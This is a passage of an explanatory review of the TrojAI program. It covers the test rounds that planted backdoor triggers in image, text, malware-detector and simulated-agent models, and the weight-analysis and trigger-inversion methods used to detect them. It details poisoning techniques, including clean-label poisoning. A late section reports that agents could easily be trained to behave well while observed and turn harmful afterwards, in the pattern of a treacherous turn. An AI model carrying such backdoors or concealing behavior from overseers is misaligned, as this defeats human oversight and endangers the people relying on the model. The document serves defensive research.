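| Plan, stage 3 | 3, all clean | 1,000 | 50% | Images |
| Plan, stage 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | Images |
| Plan, stage 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | Audio |
| Plan, stage 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | Text |
| Round 1, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | Images |
| Round 3, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 50% | Images |
| Round 8, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 50% | Text |
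| Round 12, December 2022 | 120 | 120 | 50% | PDF malware |
| First language model round, April 2024 | 2, both poisoned | 12 | 50% | Large language models |

Everyone was supposed to move to the next stage once the teams had reached the current goal, but the program followed this rule for only one round. In October 2020, Kulp-McDowall told participants that NIST was going straight from Round 2 to Round 3, partly because of concerns about false positives in the Round 2 data. Round 3 repeated Round 2 with networks that the staff had trained to resist adversarial examples.

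The public sets shrank unevenly, as the plan had suggested they might. The program wanted detectors that users could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* lists a training set of one clean and one poisoned model for a round on removing trojans. In the first language model round, NIST released only two poisoned models and referred teams to a public repository for clean ones. The program's closing tally doesn't match this, as it gives 12 public models for that round. Stage 3 of the plan would have been stricter, with three clean models and no example of a trojan. That is closer to the position of a real buyer, who has probably never seen one.

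Small test sets also make scores less precise. Twelve models, six clean and six trojaned, make only 36 clean-trojaned pairs, so ranking one pair in the wrong order lowers the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03. A gap of that size between two teams means little.

Detectors got more time than planned. The plan was 1,000 test models in 24 hours, or about a minute and a half per model. Round 3 allowed 36 hours for 288 models, or seven and a half minutes each. By 2024 the limit per model was 15 minutes in NIST's *cyber git dec2024*, the last malware-related round, and 30 minutes in the first language model round. Longer limits favor slow methods that a user with a thousand models to scan could not run on the same hardware.

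No round used audio, although IARPA lists it among the kinds of AI in which trojans can occur. The program focused on images, text, cybersecurity and simulated agents.

The larger departure from the plan was in how rare trojans were. Three of the six planned stages had trojans in only 2% of the models, but NIST's documentation shows no round with a rate that low. NIST's documentation and catalog entries give 50% for Round 3 (*image-classification-dec2020*), Rounds 4, 8 and 12, and the malware round of August 2024, a figure that fits the program's overall share.

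A likely reason for poisoning half the models is that researchers learn more per model about which triggers are hard to find. A test set of 1,000 models with 2% poisoned would contain only 20 trojans. Size was not the obstacle to a 2% round, since Stage 2 called for 2,000 models in all and the text round of March 2021 had 2,664. The half-poisoned design is sensible for studying trojans, but it doesn't show how well the detectors would work where trojans are rare and most alarms may be false.

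The planners set a demanding target of 0.049 for that case. A detector that always answers 0.02 already scores 0.098 on such a set, because it is nearly always right. A well-calibrated detector could reach the target by flagging 20 of the 1,000 models and being right about 14 of them, which leaves six false alarms among the 980 clean models. The balanced rounds could hardly have measured such a low false-alarm rate. Round 3 had 144 clean models in its test set, so a single false alarm gave a rate of 0.7%, slightly higher than six in 980.

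## Test rounds for images, text, malware detectors and simulated agents

Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI as a series of rounds of "(ideally) increasing difficulty". Between rounds, the test team might change the kind of trigger, the task or the number of public models, and it often changed several at once. The table below lists the 23 datasets used to test detectors on anything other than generative language models. They contain 18,759 of the program's 19,264 models, counting the public, test and holdout sets.

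| Date | Task | Models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,200 | One-color polygons on invented traffic signs |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 1,392 | Whole-image color filters, up to 25 classes |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 1,584 | Networks hardened against adversarial examples |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,583 | Hardening continued |
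| March 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 2,664 | First text round |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 1,008 | 48 public models, down from 1,656 |
| May 2021 | Named entities | 960 | A label for every word |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 840 | Answers taken from a passage |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 1,050 | One detector for all three tasks |
| July or August 2022 | Object detection | 432 | Triggers that act on boxes |
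| September 2022 | Image classification | 720 | 288 public models, down from 1,000 or more |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 360 | Poisoned files with correct labels |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 486 | Aerial photographs as well as synthetic scenes |
| July 2023 | LavaWorld agents | 714 | First agents |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 360 | Model files about three-quarters larger than in 2021 |
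| August 2023 | Randomized LavaWorld agents | 814 | A trigger that can occur naturally |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 360 | Triggers confined to an app's manifest |
| February 2024 | Botnet traffic | 144 | Networks that read raw bytes |
| March 2024 | Botnet traffic | 480 | Scrambled network addresses |
| August 2024 | Windows malware | 1,044 | Triggers added to the program files themselves |
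| September 2024 | Colorful Memory agents | 144 | Agents that need a memory |
| October 2024 | Safety Gymnasium agents | 240 | Continuous movement |
| December 2024 | Security (cyber-git) | 180 | Last dataset |

The counts come from Reese and colleagues, who date the first object detection round to August 2022, while NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* gives July. Reese and colleagues count the models in the last round but don't describe it with the other security rounds.

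### Images

Round 1 gave detectors a fairly narrow task, with polygons and five kinds of sign, and Round 2 was much more varied. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes networks that had 5 to 25 classes each and came from more than 20 architectures, up from three in Round 1. Detectors also got fewer ordinary images, 10 or 20 per class instead of 100.

Some Round 2 trojans affected every class and others only one or two. Reese and colleagues call a trigger global if it sends pictures of any class to the attacker's chosen class, and class-conditional if it works only on pictures of a particular class. Suppose a detector pastes a candidate patch onto a mixed batch of pictures for a network with 25 classes. The right patch for a global trojan changes nearly every prediction. If the trojan affects only one class, the right patch changes about 4% of them, and a patch might change that many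 in a clean network just by covering part of the sign. Testing one pair of source and target classes at a time works better, but 25 classes make 600 pairs, up from 20 in Round 1.

Round 2 also used color filters as triggers. The staff applied a filter, such as a sepia tone, to the whole picture, and the network misread the sign. Reese and colleagues call these "instagram-triggers" because they imitate the filters in photo apps. Many detectors looked for a compact area of the picture with an outsized effect on the answer. A patch that covers 5% of a 224-by-224 picture changes about 2,500 pixels, but a filter can change all 50,176, most of them only a little. A search designed to favor small patches will therefore reject a filter trigger even if it comes close to finding it. A detector can search for color changes too, but only if its author thought of that kind of trigger beforehand.

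Filters tested that assumption well. They are an impractical way to attack a car, because the attacker would need access to the camera's lens to tint the whole image, but they suit an attacker who uploads photographs to a service that classifies them.

In other image models, the trigger worked only in a certain place or color. A polygon might have an effect only in the lower left of the sign, or only if it was red. These conditions hinder a detector that improves its guess in small steps, because a guess that is nearly right, such as an orange polygon close to the correct spot, may give no indication that the detector is getting closer.

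A single model could have up to four triggers. In one example from Reese and colleagues, a red polygon made the model label class 2 as class 3, and a blue one made it label class 2 as class 4. The staff could have added more, but they expected a network with many triggers to make more ordinary mistakes, and a detector might then flag it for poor training rather than for its triggers.

In Round 3 the staff responded to those mistakes, and to adversarial examples, with adversarial training, which means showing a network adversarial examples with their correct labels while it learns. NIST lists two methods and three strengths, the strongest of which could change a pixel's brightness by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255. NIST used adversarial training again for Round 4, in February 2021.

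The idea was that if accidental weaknesses became rarer, a patch that changed the network's answer would more likely be a planted one. But this training protects a network against faint changes spread over a whole picture, and a network that resists those can still give the wrong answer when a bold patch makes a large change in one spot. That may be part of why false positives remained a problem until the program ended.

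### Text

With text, the detectors lost an advantage they had with images. Pixel brightness varies smoothly, so a detector can calculate which slight change to each pixel would push the network towards a given answer, make the change, and repeat until something like the trigger emerges. Reese and colleagues call this a boon to trigger inversion. Words don't vary smoothly, so a detector can't adjust them in the same way. Trying every phrase isn't practical either, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words makes 27 trillion three-word phrases.

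The first text models, which NIST released in March 2021 as Round 5, judged the sentiment of English text as positive or negative. A month later the team repeated the task with 48 labeled public models for training detectors instead of 1,656, while the hidden test set stayed about the same size, at 480 models. Because the task stayed the same, a drop in a detector's score between the two rounds probably came from the shortage of training examples.

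The triggers were words or short phrases somewhere in the input. Some combined words that don't normally go together, and others were common idioms. Reese and colleagues explain that both kinds have drawbacks for the attacker. A string of random words hardly ever appears by accident, but a person who reads the input is likely to notice it. An idiom attracts no attention, but an innocent user will eventually type it and set off the trojan.

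The program never tried the textual equivalent of a color filter, a quality of the whole text such as an archaic style. An attacker might well like such a trigger because it leaves no odd phrase for a reader to notice and no short string for a detector to reconstruct. The text classifiers therefore tested detectors only on local triggers, and the image rounds had already shown the test team that a detector could depend on triggers being local.

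The model's output changed next, when *Round7 is Live on the Leaderboard* (TrojAI, 2021) announced a round on named entity recognition. A sentiment classifier gives one answer for the whole text, but named entity recognition requires a label for each word. In "Maria flew to Lisbon", the model should mark Maria as a person and Lisbon as a place. A trojan can corrupt one of those labels and leave the rest alone, so a detector that looks only at the overall error rate could miss it.

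The September 2021 round used extractive question answering, in which a model receives a question and a passage and marks the part of the passage that contains the answer. Any part of the given passage could be the answer, so the task had no fixed list of classes, which *Neural Cleanse* and similar methods depend on.

In January 2022 the team combined the three text tasks in one round, called "summary" even though none of its models did summarization. According to NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, a detector had to work on sentiment, named entity and question answering models, which tested whether a method could generalize. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked in one domain often failed in another, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their techniques. The program returned to question answering once more in August 2023, with larger models and 120 public examples.

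### Objects in a scene

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognizes in a picture and labels it, so a trojan can corrupt its output in more ways than it can an image classifier's. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could delete a box, add one around nothing, move one away from its object, or change its label.

Reese and colleagues illustrate deletion with a photograph of several zebras, one of which has a patch on its side. The model finds every zebra except that one. This failure is hard for a defender to recognize because clean detectors also miss objects now and then. A trojaned classifier, by contrast, has to give some answer, and a wrong answer can look strange. Someone inspecting a detector has to find out whether a trojan is causing it to miss objects.

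A trigger's effect could also be local or global. A local trigger sat on an object and affected only that object. A global trigger could sit in the background and affect every object of a class, so a single mark at the side of the road might make the model miss all the cars. A trojan detector that looks for such a trigger on the affected objects won't find it.

The zebra photograph comes from MS-COCO, a large public collection of everyday pictures used to train the models in the first of these rounds. NIST built the second round, in February 2023, from synthetic street scenes and DOTA_v2, a collection of aerial photographs. In one of the aerial photographs, the trigger sits in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for part of the scene. NIST also gave the polygons a texture, which a detector would have to reconstruct along with the shape and color.

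These rounds may have been easier in one way, because the test team started from public models instead of training from scratch, which tends to help methods that compare weights. A high score on object detection therefore isn't enough to tell whether a performer had found a good way to look for deleted boxes or had benefited from the common starting point.

### Malware detectors

In the security rounds, the attacker has an obvious motive. If a company uses a neural network to sort malicious files from harmless ones, an attacker who has planted a trojan in the network can add the trigger to a malicious file and get it past the network.

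The networks in the PDF round of December 2022 were tiny, with two to seven layers. The files for all 360 take up 61 megabytes, less than the average for one image classifier in Round 1. A program called Mimicus turned each PDF into 135 numbers, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects, and the network used these to classify the PDF as harmless or malicious. The training data had 9,000 harmless files and 10,982 malicious ones. A trigger set between 3 and 30 of the 135 numbers to fixed values.

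In the image rounds, the staff gave pictures with a trigger a false label, so a person who looked through the training data could have spotted a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. In the PDF, Android and network traffic rounds, they used clean-label poisoning, which leaves every label correct, so checking the labels would not reveal it. They put the trigger only into harmless files, which were labeled "benign". The network learns to treat the trigger as evidence that a file is harmless, and later classifies malicious files that contain the trigger as harmless too.

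Clean-label poisoning also fits what an attacker can do in practice. Collections of malware and ordinary software depend on files from many sources, and an outsider who contributes a file usually can't choose its label. The attack requires only harmless files, which are the easiest kind to get accepted.

Unlike an image trigger, a PDF trigger also had to correspond to a working file, because an attacker sends a victim a file, not a list of numbers. For instance, a document can't have more JavaScript objects than it has objects in total. The staff used Mimicus to check whether each altered list of numbers still corresponded to a valid PDF, and discarded every sample that failed.

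The Android round applied the same principle more strictly. Its data set, Drebin, contains 5,560 malicious apps and 123,453 harmless ones from 2010 to 2012. Researchers had described the apps with about 525,000 yes-or-no features. The triggers could change only an app's manifest, the file where it declares the hardware and permissions it needs. An app can request a permission it never uses, so its author can add one without breaking the app.

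Reese and colleagues report that their small networks reached 99% accuracy on a reduced set of these features, compared with 97% for the simpler method in the original research. But if the test data had the same mix of apps as the whole set, a program that called every app harmless would have been almost 96% accurate. High accuracy on such data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network catches most of the malware, and a trojan detector may confuse a network that misses malware without any tampering with one deliberately trained to miss it.

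The staff also tried existing trojan detectors on the Android models while designing the round, to make sure it would be difficult. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of trigger.

In the two 2024 rounds on botnet traffic, the networks worked on raw data. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that receive commands over the internet, and the networks had to distinguish those commands from the traffic of programs like Gmail and Skype. Each network received the first 784 bytes of a session as a 28-by-28 grayscale image, with one byte per pixel, which let the staff reuse well-known image architectures. The trigger had to stay within the payload, the part of a packet that carries the message, because changing the headers could have made the packet invalid.

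A month after the first of these rounds, the staff ran the task again but replaced the addresses in every packet with random ones. Otherwise, a network could learn the addresses of the infected machines in the data set and never learn what botnet traffic looks like. Such a network would be a poor botnet detector. It would also make a test for trojans harder to interpret, because a network that has learned to associate certain header bytes with safe or malicious traffic has something much like a trigger, even though nobody planted one.

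For the Windows round of August 2024, the staff switched from working with summaries of files to altering the files themselves. To insert a trigger, they added a new section containing an arbitrary sequence of bytes to a program. The networks read the raw bytes of a piece of malware and identified its packer, a tool that compresses or disguises a program. When the trigger was present, a trojaned network became more likely to answer "upx", a common packer. The trigger was the most realistic of the security rounds because it was part of an actual file. The harm was milder, because an analyst who gets the wrong packer still knows that the file is malware.

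The rule about valid files makes these rounds more realistic and also gives defenders some help, because a detector can ignore any trigger that no working file could contain. For the Android models, this narrows the search from hundreds of thousands of features to the declarations in the manifest. Defenders of road sign classifiers have no comparable rule, since people can stick almost anything on a sign.

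### Agents in simulated worlds

The remaining rounds used agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in a simulated world and receives rewards for certain outcomes, and training adjusts its network so that it collects more reward. Because this method has no fixed set of labeled examples to poison, the test team altered the world and its rewards instead.

Early in the program, Kiourti and colleagues planted trojans in agents that play Atari games, using a gray square in the corner of the screen as the trigger. Ashcraft and Karra, two researchers at Johns Hopkins APL, then did something similar with the game Boxing. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) reports that their agent won by an average of 52 points in ordinary games and lost by an average of 60 when one corner of the picture was gray. The test team wanted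 something other than another image trojan, so it turned to MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

In LavaWorld, the first agent round, the agent starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the opposite corner. A line of deadly "lava" squares with a single gap lies across its path. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it, as 147 whole numbers, three for each square. If it reaches the goal at step t of a possible T, its reward is

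1 − 0.9 t/T

and it gets nothing otherwise. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that arrives after 20 steps earns about 0.93. The trigger was a change to the numbers: the staff multiplied all of them by a constant or added a constant to them. The trojaned agent then walked into the lava on purpose. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, report that it did so in 98% of runs with the trigger and reached the goal in at least 98% of runs without it.

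LavaWorld was a good exercise for the detectors but a poor model of an attack. The numbers in an ordinary observation run from 0 to 10, and the trigger pushed many of them far beyond that range. Any user could block nearly all such triggers with a line of code that rejects numbers above 10. The attacker would also need to intercept and change the numbers between the agent's sensors and its network. Someone who could do that could show the agent a false map without using a trojan.

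### Triggers that can occur naturally

Ashcraft and Karra had proposed a way around this in 2021. They call a trigger in-distribution if the environment can produce it as an observation, and simple if it can't, like the multiplied numbers in LavaWorld. An attacker has to interfere with the signal to insert a simple trigger. An in-distribution trigger reaches the network through its ordinary sensors, so the attacker only has to make it appear in the environment. IARPA's example of the military patch is in-distribution, because soldiers already wear patches.

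This makes the attack more realistic but makes it harder to keep the trigger rare. Ashcraft and colleagues note that the attacker needs a pattern that can occur by chance but is unlikely to.

The sticky note on the stop sign fits their classification less neatly. Ashcraft and colleagues treat it as out-of-distribution and point out that changes of angle or light can stop a network from recognizing it. Yet Gu and colleagues stuck a real note on a real sign, and the attack worked without any access to the camera. Stop signs with notes on them can occur in the world, although they hardly ever do. An attacker needs a trigger he can produce by ordinary means, and in-distribution triggers reliably meet that need, though they are not the only ones that can.

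Randomized LavaWorld, in August 2023, was the first round with such a trigger for agents. The staff scattered ten lava squares at random over the grid, so almost any small arrangement could occur by chance. The trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a plus sign. By a rough count, this shape appears by chance in between one in 1,800 and one in 9,000 layouts, depending on whether the 11-by-11 grid includes its outer wall. A buyer who ran 1,000 test episodes would more likely than not miss it. Majurski (2023) wrote in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that the staff would start by releasing a single example model, so the performers had little to work from at first.

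Ashcraft and colleagues report that trojaned agents in this world succeeded in 93% of the episodes with the trigger, where success normally meant stepping into the lava plus sign. Clean agents were also counted as successful in about a quarter of those episodes, probably because an agent sometimes reached the goal without ever seeing the plus sign and the scoring treated that as correct. The same scoring would have raised the trojaned agents' result. If so, they stepped into the lava in about 91% of the episodes in which they saw the trigger, so the trojan was still reliable.

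The Colorful Memory round, in September 2024, required an agent with memory. The agent saw a ball or a key in the starting room, walked down a corridor, and had to choose the matching object at the far end, with the first one out of sight. The walls had random colors, six in all, and the trigger was a particular combination of them. A trojaned agent that had seen the trigger went to the wrong object. It had to remember both the object and whether the trigger had appeared, and the test team thought this kind of network might be harder for the performers to inspect.

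Triggers with more colored squares were better hidden. Nine squares at the far end of the corridor allow 6⁹ (10,077,696) combinations, so a buyer would almost never meet the right one by accident. The team also made triggers from three squares in the starting room. These allow only 216 combinations, so the trigger would appear four or five times on average in 1,000 test episodes. It might still escape notice, because an agent that fails in five episodes out of 1,000 looks like a good agent that occasionally makes mistakes.

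The trojaned agents also tended to misbehave when the colors only resembled the trigger, and the staff had to train this out of them. A real attacker would have the same problem. A trojan that also responds to similar inputs has many more triggers than its author intended, so testers are more likely to find one.

The last agent round, Safety Gymnasium, came closest to a physical machine. In a physics simulation, a three-wheeled car uses lidar to measure the distance to objects in every direction. It should drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while teal cubes move around at random. The trigger was two cubes that kept a fixed position relative to the car, for instance one on each side. A real-world equivalent might be two vehicles that pull up beside a self-driving car and stay there. In experiments by Ashcraft and colleagues, trojaned cars drove to the red circle in 98% of runs with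 the trigger, compared with 3 or 4% for clean cars.

Even this trigger was hard to classify. Two cubes may be in the right places at any given moment, so each observation lies inside Ω, but cubes moving at random would almost never follow the car in formation. Ashcraft and colleagues say that this problem doesn't arise for their cars, whose networks see one moment at a time, but they leave the question open for networks that see a whole sequence. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously defined in-distribution triggers or established when they are the greater risk.

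### How often the trojans took

The test team recorded how often its attempts to train an agent succeeded. The table shows figures from Ashcraft and colleagues, who counted a model as successful if it behaved correctly, or for a trojaned model misbehaved as intended, in at least 95% of episodes.

| World | Trigger | Clean agents that learned the task | Trojaned agents that learned the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
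| LavaWorld | Altered numbers | 415 of 450 (92%) | 242 of 450 (54%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Pattern of lava squares | 496 of 496 (100%) | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | Wall colors | 90 of 180 (50%) | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Safety Gymnasium | Position of two cubes | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can take more effort to plant. The Randomized LavaWorld results support this, but nearly every attempt in Safety Gymnasium worked. The runs also covered many settings, some of them presumably bad, so the percentages depend on which ones the team tried. Even the lowest success rate, 13%, is no great obstacle to an attacker, who would need seven or eight attempts on average and could discard the failures.

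In Colorful Memory, 86% of the trojaned agents learned the ordinary task, compared with 50% of the clean ones. This seems odd, because one would expect a second behavior to make training harder. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the extra training needed for the trojan improved the agents in general, but they aren't sure.

They call all four worlds toy problems, which is fair because the agents' networks were small and none of them controlled a real machine. The rounds could show whether detectors worked on models that take actions instead of giving labels, but not how a trojan planted in a simulation would behave in a robot, where the sensors are noisy and the trigger looks slightly different each time.

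### Several agents, and the treacherous turn

The test team also tried two ideas that never became rounds. One was a trojan in a group of agents. In a game called Pursuit, four agents have to surround a fleeing target. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one of them to come within a step of completing the circle and then hold back, which would look to an observer like clumsiness. Reese and colleagues think that trojans in groups could be much harder to identify, especially if the agents divided the bad behavior among themselves, but the team didn't go further because other work took priority.

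The other idea was the treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that learns an undesirable behavior and conceals it from the people watching it until they can no longer stop it. In his example, a machine that makes paperclips behaves well while its makers can switch it off, then turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The pattern resembles a trojan whose trigger is the loss of human control, except that nobody planted it.

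The test team tested whether reinforcement learning would produce such a turn by itself. In simple simulated worlds, a signal or a second agent stood in for the observer, and the rewards gave the agent a reason to make the turn. According to Reese and colleagues, no agent made it. The team then found that it could easily plant similar behavior, either with the poisoning methods it used elsewhere or by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy examples of what it should do.

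The negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems. Reese and colleagues don't say how many worlds or training runs they tried, and the worlds were simple. The failure also has an ordinary explanation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent has already tried, and an agent that acts almost at random at first will seldom behave well for a long stretch and then switch at exactly the right moment.

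The planted version is more informative because it shows that the methods for making TrojAI's test models were enough to train a network to behave well under observation and badly afterwards. The team could have used such agents to check whether trojan detectors catch this behavior, but none of the four agent rounds included them.

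## How the detectors worked

Over these rounds the performers tried many ideas and settled on two kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of tampering in the numbers that make up a model, without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly, searching for an input change that makes it misbehave as a trojan's trigger would. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, though the scores for individual rounds are more mixed.

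### Statistics that ignore the order of neurons

Comparing two models weight by weight fails partly because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. For example, a layer might have two neurons with weights (0.3, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). If training had put the neurons in the opposite order, and the next layer's connections had moved with them, the network would give the same answers. But its weights would be listed as 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1, which differs from the original list at every position.

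Some quantities don't depend on the order. In both versions the largest weight is 0.4, the mean is 0.2, and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) is 0.55. Now suppose that poisoning raises the 0.4 to 0.9. The largest weight becomes 0.9, the mean 0.325 and the norm 0.97. A classifier that has seen many labeled models might learn this rule for the probability of a trojan:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(6.5 − 10 × largest weight))

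It gives 0.08 for the clean layer and 0.92 for the poisoned one.

The ICSI team did this on a much larger scale. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, it computed extremes, averages, several norms, measures of lopsidedness and singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in each of its main directions. A random forest or gradient boosting machine, both of which combine many decision trees, then learned which combinations of these numbers were associated with trojans.

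The ICSI detector was often fast and very accurate. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on PDF malware, Android malware and the LavaWorld agents, and it scanned the PDF models in about ten minutes. On the second object detection round, it scored 0.75 and took 34 hours because it computed singular values for many layers. On botnet traffic it scored 0.72, and its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than guessing, so it assigned high probabilities to some wrong answers.

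Trojans are harder to detect from a model's weights than the toy example suggests. A network that reacts strongly to a small trigger ought to have larger weights, so Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, compared the weight norms of clean and poisoned image classifiers from September 2022. The average norms overlapped too much to tell the two groups apart. Yet a random forest given the norm of each layer separately correctly classified about 64% of models it hadn't seen. The combination of norms therefore contains some evidence of a trojan, but Huster and colleagues concede that they have no strong explanation for why.

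### SRI's permutation-invariant network

ICSI chose its statistics by hand, while SRI's team wanted a network that would learn its own. The team first worked out what form such a network could take if it had to ignore the order of its inputs.

Suppose a function takes three numbers and must give the same result in whatever order they come. If it consists of a constant, linear terms and quadratic terms, it has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. Because swapping any two inputs must change nothing, the three linear coefficients have to be equal. The nine quadratic ones shrink to two, c₀ for each number times itself and c₁ for each product of two different numbers. That leaves

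f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

with four free coefficients. The saving grows with the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, an unrestricted function of this kind has 1,001,001 coefficients and the order-blind one still has four, and computing it takes only two sums. For a whole weight matrix, where rows and columns can change places separately, the same argument leads to sums of products along rows and columns. SRI alternated sums of this kind with small ordinary networks to build its detector.

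Using histograms of weights and singular values, the detector scored 0.98 on LavaWorld and 0.88 on the first object detection round, but 0.68 on the image classifiers of September 2022 and 0.67 on PDF malware. When SRI gave it the raw weights of the PDF networks, the score rose to 0.80, which suggests that the histograms had lost useful information. Raw weights were practical only because those networks were tiny. For ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the intermediate results did not fit in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

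ICSI's hand-picked statistics scored 0.99 on the same PDF models. Reese and colleagues suggest that SRI's network may have discarded too much information, since it treated layers as well as neurons as interchangeable. This was meant to help it handle unfamiliar architectures, but it also hides which layer an odd statistic came from.

### Linear weight analysis

Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton Labs, asked whether clean and poisoned models could be separated by a weighted sum of their weights. Where the test team had fine-tuned the models from a known source, the method subtracts the source's weights. It divides each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation, then keeps the 25 tensors that best separate clean from poisoned models in training. Within those it ranks every single weight k by

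σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

where AUCₖ is the ROC-AUC a detector would have if it looked at that weight alone. A weight with an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because it is reliably lower in poisoned models. The top 1,000 weights go into a logistic regression, which has the same form as the rule in the toy example but with 1,000 inputs instead of one.

Subtracting the original weights shifts every model by the same amount, so it would not help such a classifier by itself. It helps because the method then divides by the standard deviation, which would otherwise mostly reflect the original weights. After the subtraction, the division measures each change in the weights against the size of the other changes. On question answering models, the ROC-AUC was 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without it.

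One method for detecting trojans, used without adjustment between rounds, scored 0.96 on the first object detection round, 0.99 on images, 1.00 on LavaWorld and 0.89 on the randomized version of LavaWorld. Rival teams had generally tailored their detectors to each round.

The basic recipe relies on each weight position having the same meaning in every model, which isn't true of models trained from scratch. Huster and colleagues tried it on the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models all started from random weights, and it scored close to chance on two of the four tasks. Sorting each tensor's weights from smallest to largest raised those two scores from 0.54 to 0.87 and from 0.44 to 0.90. On the fine-tuned question answering models, where positions did have the same meaning across models, sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81.

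The agents don't fit this account. Huster and colleagues say the agents also started from random weights, yet the unsorted recipe did at least as well on them as the sorted one. Huster and colleagues don't explain this result, but perhaps the test team's agents shared a random starting point.

The method's main drawback is that it generally needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture, although 20 were enough for small networks that classified pictures of clothes. A buyer with one model of an unusual architecture would have to train about 50 more and put trojans in half of them.

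Those trojans might also differ from the ones the detector had to find. When Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on clothing classifiers with one trigger and tested it on a different trigger, it still scored between 0.83 and 1.00, so the trace wasn't specific to the trigger. But the linear method scored only 0.52 in the second object detection round, where the hidden models differed from the public ones in both data and triggers.

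### Why a large network can hide a trojan

Weight analysis gets harder as networks grow because a trojan can be spread over more weights, so each one changes less. Suppose a trigger switches on some of a layer's inputs, each with the value 1, and together they must add 8 to the score of the attacker's class. With 16 inputs, each of the weights involved has to rise by 0.5, but with 10,000 each has to rise by only 0.0008, which is easily lost in the ordinary variation between models.

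A large network has room to hide a trojan only if its main task leaves some of its capacity unused, letting the trojan spread over weights that hardly matter. If the task needs nearly all the weights, a trojan has to disturb some of them visibly.

ICSI held the data and the trigger fixed and found that its detector's accuracy fell as models grew. Reese and colleagues caution that some of the decline may come from having too few models to train the detector on, because bigger models yield more statistics and a classifier needs more examples to learn from them. Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern among the text models of January 2022, where their method did better on the smaller Electra and DistilBERT networks than on RoBERTa for question answering.

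One unusual proposal is to build models with no more capacity than the task requires, so that tampering is noticeable. This could work for something like a malware filter, but it is little use to people who start from a large general-purpose model, because they chose it for its size.

### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion looks for trojans by estimating the smallest change that makes a network assign any image to a given class. Making a clean network classify any sign as a speed limit sign takes a large change, roughly equivalent to painting a speed limit sign over it, but a sticker is enough in a trojaned network. A class that requires a much smaller change than the others is therefore suspicious.

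*Neural Cleanse* set the pattern, and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes how it and its successors set up the search. A candidate trigger has two parts, a pattern δ and a mask m that gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave the picture alone) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). A picture x with the candidate trigger becomes

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × δ

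For each suspected target class t, the detector looks for the m and δ that minimize

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ ‖m‖₁

over a handful of clean pictures. Here f is the network, L is small when the network answers t, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how much a small mask matters. Every part of this formula varies smoothly, so the detector can lower the total in small steps.

Suppose the search ends with masks of 9,000, 8,500, 9,400 and 8,800 pixels for four classes of sign and 600 for the fifth. The fifth class is probably the attacker's target because its mask is so much smaller, and the recovered pattern, δ, shows roughly what the trigger looks like. An analyst can paste this pattern onto new pictures and see the network misclassify them. This is an advantage over weight analysis, which gives only a probability that the network contains a trojan.

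This search is slow because the detector has to run it for every class. ABS, another early scanner, reduces the work by raising the activity of individual neurons to find those that can force an answer, then searching only for triggers that excite them. K-Arm, from a group at Purdue University, spends a few steps on one class, measures how fast the mask is shrinking, and usually continues with the most promising class. It adds some randomness so that classes whose masks shrink slowly at first can be searched again. In one TrojAI model, the true target still had a larger mask than many other classes after five rounds, but K-Arm found it because its mask was shrinking faster. K-Arm took 62 to 99% less time than *Neural Cleanse* and ABS.

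Small size alone is a poor guide to what a planted trigger looks like. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that many patterns besides the planted patch set off a trojan, including some that look unlike it. An unguided search often produces scattered specks. SRI's TopoTrigger therefore adds a topological penalty that grows with the number of separate pieces in the mask, which pushes the search toward one compact patch. It also runs several searches and penalizes each for resembling the earlier ones. A second network, trained on labeled models, then evaluates the candidates by their shape, color and effect. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in labeled models, so this kind of inversion also needs reference models.

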